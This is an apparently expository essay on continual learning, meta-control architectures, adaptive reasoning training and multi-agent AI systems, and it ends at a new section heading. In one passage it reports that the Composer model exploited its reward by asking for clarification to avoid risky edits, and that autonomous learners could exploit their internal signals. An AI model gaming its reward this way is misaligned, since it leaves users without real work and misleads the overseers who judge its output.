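Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models, once deployed, learn "essentially nothing". They think more training data can't solve this because real life always produces new cases and keeps changing. Their claim is true of the weights of most deployed models, and Cursor's updates are only a partial exception because people still run the process. But it is too strong as a claim about behaviour, since an agent that achieves a quarter of the possible gain has learned something.

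Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks a separate training phase is a mistake. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with him and his former student Javed. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn constantly from their own experience. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so any agent's knowledge is an approximation that it has to keep updating.

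Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. That claim goes well beyond the 2024 experiments, which showed that networks could keep learning new tasks but not that they remembered the old ones.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) give a more detailed argument for constant updating in *Position*. The world changes after release because of the agent's own actions, outside events and people's changing goals, and situations arise that training never covered. They accept that a fixed policy is enough in a small world such as checkers, where a program already plays perfectly. They contrast this with Lyft, which in 2021 began using a system that kept learning as it matched drivers with passengers. Every match moves a driver, which changes the options for the next match. Lyft credited the system with more than $30 million in extra revenue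 a year.

An agent in a large world must keep updating something, but not necessarily its weights. For example, a model with fixed weights can act on a note that a table has a new name. *CLIN* (2023), an early agent of this kind, improved with practice in a simulated science laboratory, and what it learned raised its first-attempt score on new tasks by 13 points. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026) supports the same approach with memory systems designed automatically for each kind of work. These systems consistently beat the best human-designed ones, so the weak results for notes on Continual Learning Bench may be partly due to poor design.

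Notes seem less promising for skills that are hard to put into words. People can't learn to ride a bicycle from written instructions alone, and what a robot learns about how cloth folds may be just as hard to write down. The fixed weights also limit what a model can do with a note, much as a beginner's lack of skill limits what they can do with an expert's notebook.

A fair test would be to give three copies of one model the same year of work. One copy would forget everything between tasks, one would keep notes, and one would update its weights. If the copy with notes did hardly better than the forgetful one, that would support Dupoux and colleagues. If the copy that updated its weights moved steadily ahead as its experience outgrew the context window, without losing its old skills, that would support Sutton and Javed. If the copy with notes did just as well all year, changing the weights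 would be unnecessary for that kind of work.

Existing tests cover only parts of this comparison. Epoch AI has agents play the card game Earthborne Rangers ten times and counts only the last two games. When the harness compacts the history, agents can keep specific information only by writing notes, so the test measures how well they can learn using notes alone. Continual Learning Bench did not include any systems that update their weights, but Asawa and colleagues hope other researchers will add some.

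## Deciding when to observe, explore, plan or act

An agent that can update its own weights also needs to decide when to do so. Cursor's staff decide when to update Composer. Other abilities raise the same problem, since a machine isn't acting while it stops to plan, and it gives up some reward when it explores. Meta-control is the process that decides when a system observes, explores, plans, acts or updates itself.

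In theory, AIXI's single formula can do all this, but it ignores the time computation takes. A real machine takes time to calculate, and it can't know exactly how useful more calculation would be without doing some of it. If a pedestrian is six seconds away, the machine needs some way to stop planning in time to act.

### Engineers do most of the switching

In current AI, people make most of these decisions in advance. Developers usually train a language model first on text and then by reinforcement learning. Dupoux and colleagues call such sequences rigid and say that experts arrive at them by trial and error. Suppose that during reinforcement learning a model keeps failing tasks that involve a laboratory method its training text hardly covered. A student would stop and find a textbook, but the model keeps trying until an engineer notices the gap and adds suitable text to the training data.

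Dupoux and colleagues proposed in March 2026 that machines make these decisions themselves. Their design has a System A that learns by observation, a System B that learns by action, and a System M that routes data between them. A and B are ways of learning, unlike Daniel Kahneman's similarly named System 1 and System 2, which are fast and slow ways of reaching an answer.

### What observation and action give each other

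Infants learn both by observing and by acting. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months observation has made them specialise in human faces and lose sensitivity to others. They learn to walk by rolling, crawling and falling, rather than starting by copying how adults move.

Each system can make up for some of the other's weaknesses.

| Direction | What it supplies | Example |
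|---|---|---|
| A to B | Compact descriptions of situations and actions | A program learns Atari games from a summary of the screen instead of from every pixel |
| A to B | Predictions of what an action will do | MuZero and Dreamer use learned models to choose or practise actions |
| A to B | Curiosity signals | An agent earns a reward for going where its predictions fail |
| B to A | Data chosen to improve predictions | A baby turns toward something it can't yet predict |
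| B to A | Useful data as a by-product | A child reaching for a cup sees it from new angles |

Compact descriptions matter because robots and animated figures can have 200 to 300 independent movements. Even two settings for each of 200 movements would give about 10⁶⁰ combinations at every moment, far too many to learn about by trial and error.

If a curiosity signal always rewarded surprise, an agent might stare at television static, which never becomes predictable. Infants avoid this problem by attending most to sequences of intermediate complexity, which they may be able to learn to predict.

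### The controller

System M doesn't process images or movements itself. Dupoux and colleagues compare it to the software that decides where data goes in a computer network. It follows a policy of its own,

a_M = π_M(s_M)

where s_M is a small set of signals about the state of the whole system and a_M is a change in how the parts connect.

Some of the signals, such as prediction error, confidence and novelty, indicate how well the other parts are working. Others come from built-in detectors for important things in the environment, such as faces, heights or an object approaching fast. In a machine with a body, the rest indicate its physical condition, such as low energy or damage.

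In response, M can open or close the paths between the sensors, the memory, the two learning systems (A and B) and the muscles or motors. It can also switch A and B between learning and running without learning, or give them targets and rewards. To plan, for instance, M sends B's proposed actions to A's world model instead of to the muscles. To learn from past experience, it shuts off the sensors and feeds both systems from memory.

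A and B learn throughout the machine's life, but Dupoux and colleagues propose that M's core policy should be "an evolutionarily fixed transition table". One advantage is that learning can start before A and B work well. A needs the data that B gathers and B needs A's descriptions, so a controller that also had to learn would depend on error signals from two systems that did not work yet. The signals M responds to can be simple enough to build in. The infant preference for faces, for example, amounts to a preference for a dark T shape on a white background.

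They admit that a fixed controller may seem extreme, since people learn new ways of learning at school. They answer that fixed rules can support learning from other people if M always responds to signs such as pointing or direct gaze by sending whatever the teacher indicates to A or B. This explains how a pupil can learn from a teacher, but it is less convincing for a student who learns when to reread a chapter and when to take a practice test, because the switching itself seems to have changed.

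### A toddler with a new toy

Dupoux and colleagues give the example of a toddler who has a new toy and may explore it at random, watch another child, follow an adult's instructions or pause to imagine what the toy could do. Suppose the toy is a box with a lever that opens the lid. The signals and switches below are from their list of ones found in people and animals.

| Event | Signal | What System M does |
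|---|---|---|
| The child hits the box and it plays a tune | Unexpected result | Starts exploration, so B tries more actions and A learns to predict the results |
| The child can't open the lid, and an older child comes over and does it | Uncertainty, and a reliable person to watch | Stops the attempts and directs attention to the older child |
| A parent looks at the child and points to the lever | Signs of teaching | Treats what follows as a general lesson about the toy |
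| The lid pinches the child's finger | Pain | Cancels every plan, triggers a reflex and makes one experience enough to learn from |
| The child takes a nap | Sleep | Disconnects the senses and muscles and replays the morning from memory |

The toddler has to try the action as well as watch the older child, because it sees another person's arm and must work out which of its own movements would have the same effect. That probably takes several rounds of watching and trying. Many robots avoid this difficulty because people steer them by remote control, which records the right motor commands directly. But relying on remote control limits how many skills developers can add.

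Once the signals arrive, a short list of rules seems enough to handle the switching for the whole morning. Producing reliable signals is harder. A child who is confident but wrong about how the lid works may feel no uncertainty and keep pulling. The agents in Continual Learning Bench that held on to wrong beliefs about a database had much the same problem.

### Building it by simulated evolution

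Someone still has to find a good policy for M and good starting points for A and B. Dupoux and colleagues would do this in two nested loops. The inner loop is one simulated lifetime, in which A and B learn from an environment under a fixed M:

(next A, next B) = Update(M, A, B, environment)

The outer loop works like evolution. A set of numbers φ, comparable to a genome, specifies M and the initial A and B. At the end of each lifetime, a fitness function scores how well the agent did, and the outer loop adjusts φ to improve the scores of later generations. People would design only the fitness function and the environments.

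Training the outer loop would take an enormous amount of data, because each of its data points is a whole lifetime. Dupoux and colleagues expect it to need millions of lifetimes, each with millions of data points of its own, for a total of at least a trillion. They suggest starting in simple environments and gradually making them more varied and less predictable, so that the three systems can develop together.

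Nobody has trained such a system. Dupoux and colleagues call the design a blueprint and leave the full set of signals and connections for later work. They think autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away.

### Earlier controllers

The idea of a controller is much older than this proposal. In the layered robots that Rodney Brooks designed in the 1980s, one layer might avoid obstacles, a second wander about and a third head for distant places. All the layers run at once, and a higher one takes control by overriding signals in a lower one. A robot heading down a corridor can still dodge a person because the bottom layer keeps running. Thórisson and Helgason (2012), in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, credit this approach with dealing directly with time, but note that its designers fix every module and connection by hand, so the robot can't reorganise itself.

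Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is a cognitive architecture, a general design for how memory, perception and decision-making work together. Programmers can build many different agents on it. Soar switches to deliberation when it lacks knowledge. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes its decision cycle. Soar takes in new information, and its rules propose and evaluate possible actions. A fixed procedure then selects one, and other rules carry it out.

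Soar's cycle reaches an impasse if no rule proposes an action, if Soar can't choose between the proposals, or if it has no rule for carrying out the chosen action. Soar then opens a separate workspace, called a substate, and runs the same cycle there to resolve the impasse.

Suppose a robot has to get past a table, and its rules propose going left and going right without preferring either. In the substate it imagines both routes, finds that a chair blocks the left one, and returns a preference for the right. A learning process called chunking can then store the solution by compiling the relevant conditions and the result into a new rule, according to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026). The next time a chair blocks the left side, the robot goes right without having to imagine both routes again.

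This form of meta-control saves computation because Soar deliberates only when its rules don't settle what to do. But an impasse reveals only missing or conflicting knowledge, not mistaken knowledge. If all the robot's rules favoured the left, which is blocked, the robot would reach no impasse and would set off that way. System M would also receive prediction errors, which could reveal the mistake once the robot met the chair.

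*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent that can act in two modes and has a separate controller called the configurator. In Mode-1, a policy goes straight from what the agent perceives to an action. In Mode-2, the agent proposes a series of actions, predicts the results with its world model, improves the series and carries out the first step. The agent has only one world model, so it can plan only one complex task at a time, and the configurator has to prepare the other parts for that task. The agent also trains its Mode-1 policy to imitate the results of Mode-2, so planned behaviour can become a quick reaction with practice, much as AlphaGo Zero trained its network on the results of its search.

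LeCun would hardwire the agent's basic drives, such as avoiding damage, so that learning couldn't push them toward bad behaviour. He says much less about the configurator, the "most mysterious" part of the design, which is supposed to divide a task into subgoals. He leaves open how it could learn to do that. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) also lists building and training the configurator as unfinished work. The 2026 proposal, which LeCun co-wrote, goes further by naming a controller's inputs and outputs, but it doesn't supply the controller.

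### How far the earlier architectures got

Thórisson and Helgason compared nine architectures by imagining a robot that must explore the Amazon jungle or the surface of Mars without special preparation. They gave each architecture up to five points for acting in real time, managing limited resources (mainly through attention), learning, and improving its own way of learning.

| Architecture | Real time | Attention and resources | Learning | Improves how it learns | Total out of 20 |
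|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ikon Flux | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 17 |
| CLARION | Limited | Some | Yes | No | 15 |
| NARS | Yes | Some | Yes | No | 15 |
| Ymir | Yes | Crude | In add-ons only | No | 8 |
| Soar | No | No | Yes | No | 7 |

NARS rations processing time among competing tasks and eventually drops those that lose out. Each task has an urgency that fades at a rate that depends on a second number, its durability. Soar, by contrast, is designed on the assumption that it can always process everything it senses. Its cycles can also vary greatly in length, because an impasse may take a long time to resolve while its environment keeps changing.

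The scores are the reviewers' own best estimates, and one of the reviewers, Thórisson, designed Ymir. They call the score for Ikon Flux, the only architecture that addressed all four abilities, only indicative because nobody had yet rigorously evaluated its principles. They thought that adding such abilities to most complex systems after they are built would be intractable, which is a reason to design the controller together with the parts it controls.

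### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives a reason to distrust all these designs. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but programs that used far more computation for search or learning later overtook them. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, for example, depended on massive search. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that programming machines with people's ideas about their own thinking fails in the long run. A controller modelled on infant psychology looks like another case of this.

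Sutton does make an exception for building in "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", and a rule for when to explore is closer to a method of discovery than to a discovery. Dupoux and colleagues also wouldn't write the rule themselves. Their outer loop would find it by search and their inner loop learns, so the scheme relies on the two methods Sutton recommends.

This is a good reply as long as the outer loop is practical to run. If collecting a trillion data points is impractical, designers will be tempted to write M by hand from a list of signals seen in children and animals, and Sutton's objection would then apply in full. Even in the original scheme, people chose to have three systems, and the search can't change that. Applying Sutton's lesson more thoroughly would mean training one general network and seeing whether it learns to switch by itself.

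### Learning when to think

Reasoning models provide a small test of this. They write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps with hard questions but wastes time on easy ones. Suppose a model gets 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. It answers 95% of the easy ones correctly whether or not it reasons first, but reasoning raises its accuracy on the hard ones from 30% to 80%. A direct answer takes 50 words and a reasoned one 1,000.

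| Rule | Expected correct answers | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 69 | 5,000 |
| Reason about 40 questions at random | 77 | 43,000 |
| Reason about the 40 hard questions | 89 | 43,000 |
| Always reason | 89 | 100,000 |

A model that knows how to reason doesn't necessarily know when it needs to. In a test described in *Think or Not?* (2025), 52.1% of a small vision-language model's answers stayed correct when it skipped its reasoning, and another 14.5% were correct only when it reasoned. A model that could recognise which questions needed reasoning would save more than half the words without losing any accuracy. But when the researchers told this model to skip reasoning on simple questions, it still reasoned every time. They concluded that deciding whether to think is a separate skill that a model has to learn in training.

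Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to reason before answering. *AdaptThink* (2025) trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights to make this choice based on a question's difficulty. *Learning When to Think* (2026) reports that this method and a similar one, AutoThink, each roughly halved the length of a small model's responses while preserving or improving its accuracy.

However, this training can easily go wrong. In the example above, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and 0.1 points are deducted for reasoning. Reasoning then earns 0.79 points on average, and answering directly earns 0.69. Training therefore pushes a model that can't yet tell easy questions from hard ones to reason more often. Soon the model almost never answers directly. Like an agent that never tries the second lever, it then has little chance to discover that direct answers earn more on easy questions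 (0.95 points, compared with 0.85 for reasoning).

*Learning When to Think* calls this "routing collapse". To prevent it, the researchers made their model practise all three modes at the start, capped the use of each and penalised an unbalanced mix. The model learned to switch between modes only because people had controlled its exploration. The training method also matters. In *Ada-RS* (2026), a model trained on pairs of better and worse responses still reasoned every time, while one trained to imitate examples did so about half the time.

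Training has given these models some meta-control, but only over one switch. *Switch-Reasoner* (2026) makes the switch explicit by treating reasoning as a tool the model can call, so each decision is a visible action that training can reward. The results are also compatible with a hardwired System M, because training sets the switching rule before release and the rule then stays fixed during use, just as M's policy would stay fixed for a lifetime.

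The difference is that training rewards these models one question at a time, whereas Dupoux and colleagues would score a whole lifetime of learning. Exploring was never worthwhile when there was only one pull of the levers. Similarly, training on separate questions can teach a model when to think, but it gives the model no reason to gather information that will help only with later questions.

Larger agents switch between more activities. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra explored, took notes and planned without a separate controller, so general training can evidently produce much of this behaviour. It can also produce bad switching, as when Composer exploited its reward by asking for clarification instead of making risky edits. Dupoux and colleagues warn that autonomous learners could exploit their internal signals in similar ways, and suggest that people may need to audit System M and be able to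 constrain it. That would be easier if System M's policy were a table that people could read than in a single general network, where the switching rule is spread across the weights.

Machines have the least control over when to update their weights. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, a model that edited its own weights could decide whether to keep a change, but the researchers had decided that it should attempt one. Dupoux and colleagues propose testing how efficiently a controller changes its way of learning when the environment changes. One such test would change the rules of a game halfway through without warning, then count how many actions an agent wastes on its old strategy before it starts to explore again. The test would also check whether the agent keeps what it learns for the next game.

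## Many specialised systems working as one

A controller can also switch between separate machines, which may come from different developers. If each machine does one kind of job well, the group might be able to do almost any job, even though no single machine is general. But connecting narrow systems isn't enough by itself. An autopilot and a spam filter would gain nothing from being connected, because neither produces anything the other can use.

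### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general ability may first appear in a network of agents that are not individually general, which it calls patchwork AGI. In the paper's example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results.

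Routing means choosing an agent for each task. It works only if agents from different companies can find one another and exchange work, so the network also needs shared protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may contribute as much to general ability as improvements in the agents themselves. The network might not need a central orchestrator if agents could buy the skills they lack from one another.

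Tomašev and colleagues' main economic argument is that the most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough, which creates demand for many specialists. Their argument from ability has held up less well. They pointed out that most models had time horizons below three hours on software tasks, but the best have since passed 16 hours. A single general model may therefore reach general intelligence before any network of specialists does, even if specialists remain cheaper.

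Eric Drexler proposed a predecessor of this idea, Comprehensive AI Services, in 2019. Tomašev and colleagues summarise it as the view that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from coordinating many services, each limited to its own task, than from one all-purpose agent.

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose building such a network on purpose. They think today's language models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and programming, which already have precise formal rules. For other fields, they would first write the rules down, for example as a graph of medical facts, and use them to generate training exercises. Suppose the graph records that drug A blocks an enzyme and that the same enzyme breaks down drug B. A program could turn these two facts into a question about what happens when a patient takes both drugs.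 Small models trained on such exercises would each become expert in one field.

A small general-purpose model would then act as orchestrator. To evaluate a new medicine, it would send legal questions to one expert model and biochemistry questions to another, and the experts would reconcile their answers. Belova and colleagues expect this to use far less energy than one giant model, because only the relevant experts run. They also think that adding experts and refining the orchestrator would bring the network ever closer to the breadth of AGI. But an orchestrator needs some knowledge of both law and biochemistry to divide up a question about a new medicine, so it can't be narrow, even if it is small.

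### Recognising a patchwork AGI

A network might become general without anyone noticing, since it has no single owner who would test it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and watch for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of data. The change might be gradual, or sudden when someone introduces a better orchestrator.

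The network may include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if people did only narrow or physical jobs while the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

The test depends heavily on what "alone" means. Suppose agents B, C and D in the financial example are copies of one general model, each with a different tool. None can produce the report alone, but one copy with all three tools could. The network would pass the test only because the tools were split among its members. A fairer comparison would give a single member all the tools, time and computing power that the whole group used.

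### Errors at the hand-offs

Dividing a task also creates more places for it to go wrong. Suppose a report takes ten steps, each agent gets its step right 95% of the time, and any error ruins the result. The chance of a correct report is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

Now add a checker that catches 80% of failures and sends the work back for one more try. A step can succeed at once, or it can fail, get caught and succeed on the second try:

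0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988

When each step succeeds 98.8% of the time, the chance of a correct report rises to about 89%. This assumes that the checker never rejects good work and that the second try is as likely to succeed as the first. The table shows what happens if either assumption fails.

| Arrangement | Each step | All ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 95% | 60% |
| Checker catches 80% of failures | 98.8% | 89% |
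| Same checker, but retries succeed only half the time | 97% | 74% |
| Same checker, but it also rejects 10% of good work | 98.3% | 84% |

The third row may be the most realistic when the same model makes both attempts, because a model that misreads a filing once may well misread it again. Retrying with a different kind of agent could help, which is a reason to have varied specialists.

Hand-offs can also fail. Suppose specialists complete each step correctly 98% of the time, compared with 95% for a generalist, but 4% of their hand-offs omit something the next agent needs. Each step then succeeds 94% of the time (0.98 × 0.96), and all ten succeed 54% of the time. The specialists would complete the whole job less often than the generalist, despite being better at each step. To outperform the generalist, they would have to lose information in fewer than about 3% of hand-offs.

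### When teams beat a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most systematic experiment on teams of agents. It compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using up to nine models from three companies. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same limit on total steps.

In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In an independent team, the agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the other two kinds, agents could talk directly to one another, with or without an orchestrator. The table gives average success rates for three of the five arrangements.

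| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Research on the web | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Financial analysis divides naturally into separate tasks. One agent could study news about regulation while a second read company filings and a third looked at effects on operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and made little progress on any of them.

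Crafting doesn't divide in this way. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent was necessary. The other two used steps and produced messages for the team to read.

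Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. A strong agent leaves less room for improvement, while the coordination overhead remains. But the single agent's success rate can't be the whole explanation. On average, single agents did almost equally well on financial analysis (35%) and command-line tasks (34%), yet a centralised team did much better than a single agent on the first and worse on the second. Whether a task divides into separate parts seems to matter more than how hard it is.

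They also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures, which are easy to misread, estimate how much extra work resulted from coordination failures. Teams got tasks wrong only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

### Teams that serve customers

Customer service is a harder test of the 45% rule, because customers may reveal information late or ask for something the company forbids. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran about 7,950 conversations between agents and simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Each team consisted of three copies of the same model. An orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the company's database, and a third advised on policy.

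The teams did worse than the single agent by an average of 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). They lost in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the researchers' basic checks, and tied in the other. In two combinations, the single agent was weak enough for the 45% rule to predict that a team would help, but the teams lost by 13 and 22 points. With no limit on how much text it could generate, a team at best matched the single agent, while generating 5.5 times the typical amount of text. The researchers found no measurable reduction in forbidden changes to the database, even though the team included a policy adviser.

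Yang and Shi report a serious flaw in their teams. The orchestrator planned without seeing descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent failed to carry out about three quarters of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. They built a fix but didn't rerun the full experiment with it. The result is therefore weak evidence against well-designed teams, though it does illustrate how much a poor hand-off can hurt performance. The result also depended on which model played the simulated customer. With a different model in that role, the tie became a 10-point lead for the team.

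They also review other comparisons that limit the computing each side can use. Tran and Kiela (2026) found that a single agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest. Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) tested teams that software had designed. Most did worse than asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer, even when the team cost up to ten times as much.

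These studies give good reason to doubt that adding copies of a model usually helps. They are less informative about patchwork AGI, which depends on agents with different skills. Each of Kim and colleagues' configurations paired one model with one way of organising the work, so no agent could do anything its teammates couldn't. A direct test would combine agents that each fail at a different part of a task. It would also have to show that the gain from their skills exceeded the loss at the hand-offs.

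Developers can replace a team of agents with one agent that chooses from a library of written skills. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) finds that this can come close to a team's performance with much less text and delay. But once the library passes a certain size, the agent becomes much worse at choosing the right skill, mainly because some skills look alike. Sorting the skills into groups and having the agent choose a group first reduces the problem. A router in a network of thousands of specialists would probably face the same difficulty, since fifty of them might be listed as analysing contracts.

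### Formalising the enormous theorem

Mathematics suits teams of agents unusually well because a computer can check each piece of work. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages by roughly 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The result is about 43.1 million lines long.

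机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese report on the project, describes how the agents worked. Axiom's staff began with a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, which agents claimed from a shared list. Some agents divided theorems into smaller statements, while others searched for existing results, wrote proofs, reviewed statements or combined code. An agent that needed an unproved result could delegate the proof to another agent.

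Lean is a far better checker than the one in the hand-off example, since it rejects every invalid proof. But early in the project, agents often proved the wrong statement. 机器之心 compares this to proving that a bridge can carry heavy lorries by first assuming that its piers are strong enough. Lean accepts such a proof because the logic is valid, even though nobody has shown that the piers are strong. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that rested on such assumptions.

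The project also nearly stalled on 13 October, when dozens of agents worked all day and completed only one milestone. The remaining problems contained many smaller unsolved ones, and the agents couldn't tell how much of the whole they had finished. Axiom's staff divided the work into smaller tasks and required agents to explain how their pieces would fit together. The agents could write proofs in parallel, but at this point people had to reorganise the work.

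### Were Axiom's agents specialists?

The agents had different roles but not necessarily different abilities, since the same general model can review statements or write proofs depending on its instructions. Axiom used a changing mix of models and hasn't said which ones, so outsiders can't tell how much the agents' skills differed.

A similar project suggests that specialists weren't necessary. In August, agents running Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group that helped build the platform, reports that the agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The platform kept every statement in one shared tree and recorded the dependencies between them, so agents could work on separate branches without losing track of the whole proof. The final proof contains no unproved placeholders,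 according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

Both projects probably gained more from dividing the work than from combining different skills. If fifty agents worked throughout Axiom's 24 days, one agent would need more than three years to do the same work. That would be a large gain in speed, but it wouldn't show that the group could do something its members couldn't. The result also covers only one field, so it falls short of the breadth that Tomašev and colleagues require.

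### More with less

Some researchers would not call a network of specialised systems intelligent even if it could do almost every task. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, distinguish capability from intelligence. A calculator is capable at arithmetic but can't adapt its methods to a new kind of problem. They think intelligence means doing "more with less", by explaining or solving many things with a few ideas. Their example is the inverse square law, under which an effect becomes four times weaker at twice the distance. Physicists have applied it to gravity, electric forces, sound and light.

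On this view, adding specialists to a network gives it more abilities without making it more intelligent. Krakauer and colleagues write that a gifted mathematician is "clearly not just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators", and is often rather bad at calculating. They also emphasise how little training people can need. In one experiment, monkeys needed long trial-and-error training to learn two sets of associations between symbols. People given a verbal explanation could form a similar pattern of brain activity within minutes.

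Krakauer and colleagues doubted that language models had shown intelligence of this kind. The short symbolic rules that GPT-6 Astra wrote in ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence that one now has. But Krakauer and colleagues think such a claim requires not only good results but also evidence that the network's internal workings have reorganised around the simpler description.

### The archipelago of experts

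In *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Kilov replies that most human intelligence wouldn't meet this standard either. He draws on decades of research into how narrow expertise is. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart patients. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the positions are random.

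Expertise can even make it harder to adapt. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the best players had the most trouble adjusting. Expert accountants struggled more than novices to apply a tax law that replaced an old one.

Kilov concludes that experts succeed mainly by accumulating patterns, so they do "more with more". They seem flexible because they have met so many situations that few are new to them. He argues that if we still count people as intelligent, consistency requires us to say the same of an "archipelago of experts", a machine with millions of separate specialist modules.

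The research shows convincingly that skill in one field carries over poorly to another, but not that people consist only of such skills. The neurologist who misdiagnoses heart patients could retrain as a cardiologist, and the accountants had all once learned the old tax law. A narrow expert can still have a general ability to become an expert in something else.

One of Kilov's examples supports Krakauer and colleagues as much as it supports him. In 1980 the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. In one experiment, only 3 of the 15 who had read the story found the solution without a hint.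 In two others, where the researchers told participants to use the story, 100% and 76% found at least part of the solution.

Kilov emphasises how few people noticed on their own that a military tactic could be applied to medicine. But after one sentence of advice, most people could apply it, which is the kind of reuse with little effort that Krakauer and colleagues have in mind. The difficult part was finding the relevant idea, which the router would do in a network of specialised systems.

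### A task for which no specialist exists

Kilov's argument is easiest to test on a task that none of the experts in the archipelago was trained on. Suppose a network contains one trained copy of MuZero for each of 60 games (Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games) and a router that identifies which game is on the screen. The network would play most of the 60 very well. Given a 61st game, the router could only choose the copy trained on the most similar game, and that copy might be useless at the new one.

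The network could do better if it also included MuZero's training method as a service for creating new specialists. After perhaps 1,000 hours of play, it would have a 61st expert. But a network that started with only the training method would have learned the new game just as quickly, so the 60 existing experts would have contributed nothing. The larger network's ability to acquire skills would come from one general learning method, not from its collection of experts.

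Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when no agent has the right skill, a network could break the task into smaller ones, describe it differently or have several agents collaborate. This works for a new kind of financial report because its parts are familiar. For a game with unknown rules, an agent has to work out the rules by experimenting before the network can identify the parts. A general orchestrator might do this, but then at least one member of the network would not be a specialist. People can work out such rules without relevant expertise, as human testers did in ARC-AGI-3.

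Kilov's archipelago could therefore be general in the sense of covering many tasks if it had enough experts. Breadth alone would not make it general in the sense of acquiring new skills efficiently, and his evidence about human experts doesn't show that the archipelago could do this.

Axiom's project ran into a task for which it had no specialist. In one step of a 1986 argument, the mathematician John Walter assumed that a certain operation on one family of groups always led back to the same family. The agents found a counterexample, so this part of the proof needed a new route. According to 机器之心, Axiom's staff consulted the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and the key idea came from a theory that Solomon had proposed in 1976. The agents then devised and proved a new theorem that helped to complete the route. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route that didn't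 need the theorem.

The agents did much more than retrieve stored answers, but they had help from two of the few people who knew the subject well enough to help. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors to the project in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Because people also chose the goal and reorganised the work when it stalled, the project doesn't meet even the weaker definition of patchwork AGI, in which people do only narrow jobs.

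## Lists of required capabilities and how they combine

Axiom's agents completed an enormous proof, but mathematics is only one field. To decide whether a network or a single model is general, researchers need a list of abilities to test and a rule for combining the results. Two groups have each published a list of ten abilities drawn from human psychology. Neither has settled how much strength in one ability should offset weakness in another, and that choice alone can determine whether a system passes.

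### Ten abilities from intelligence tests

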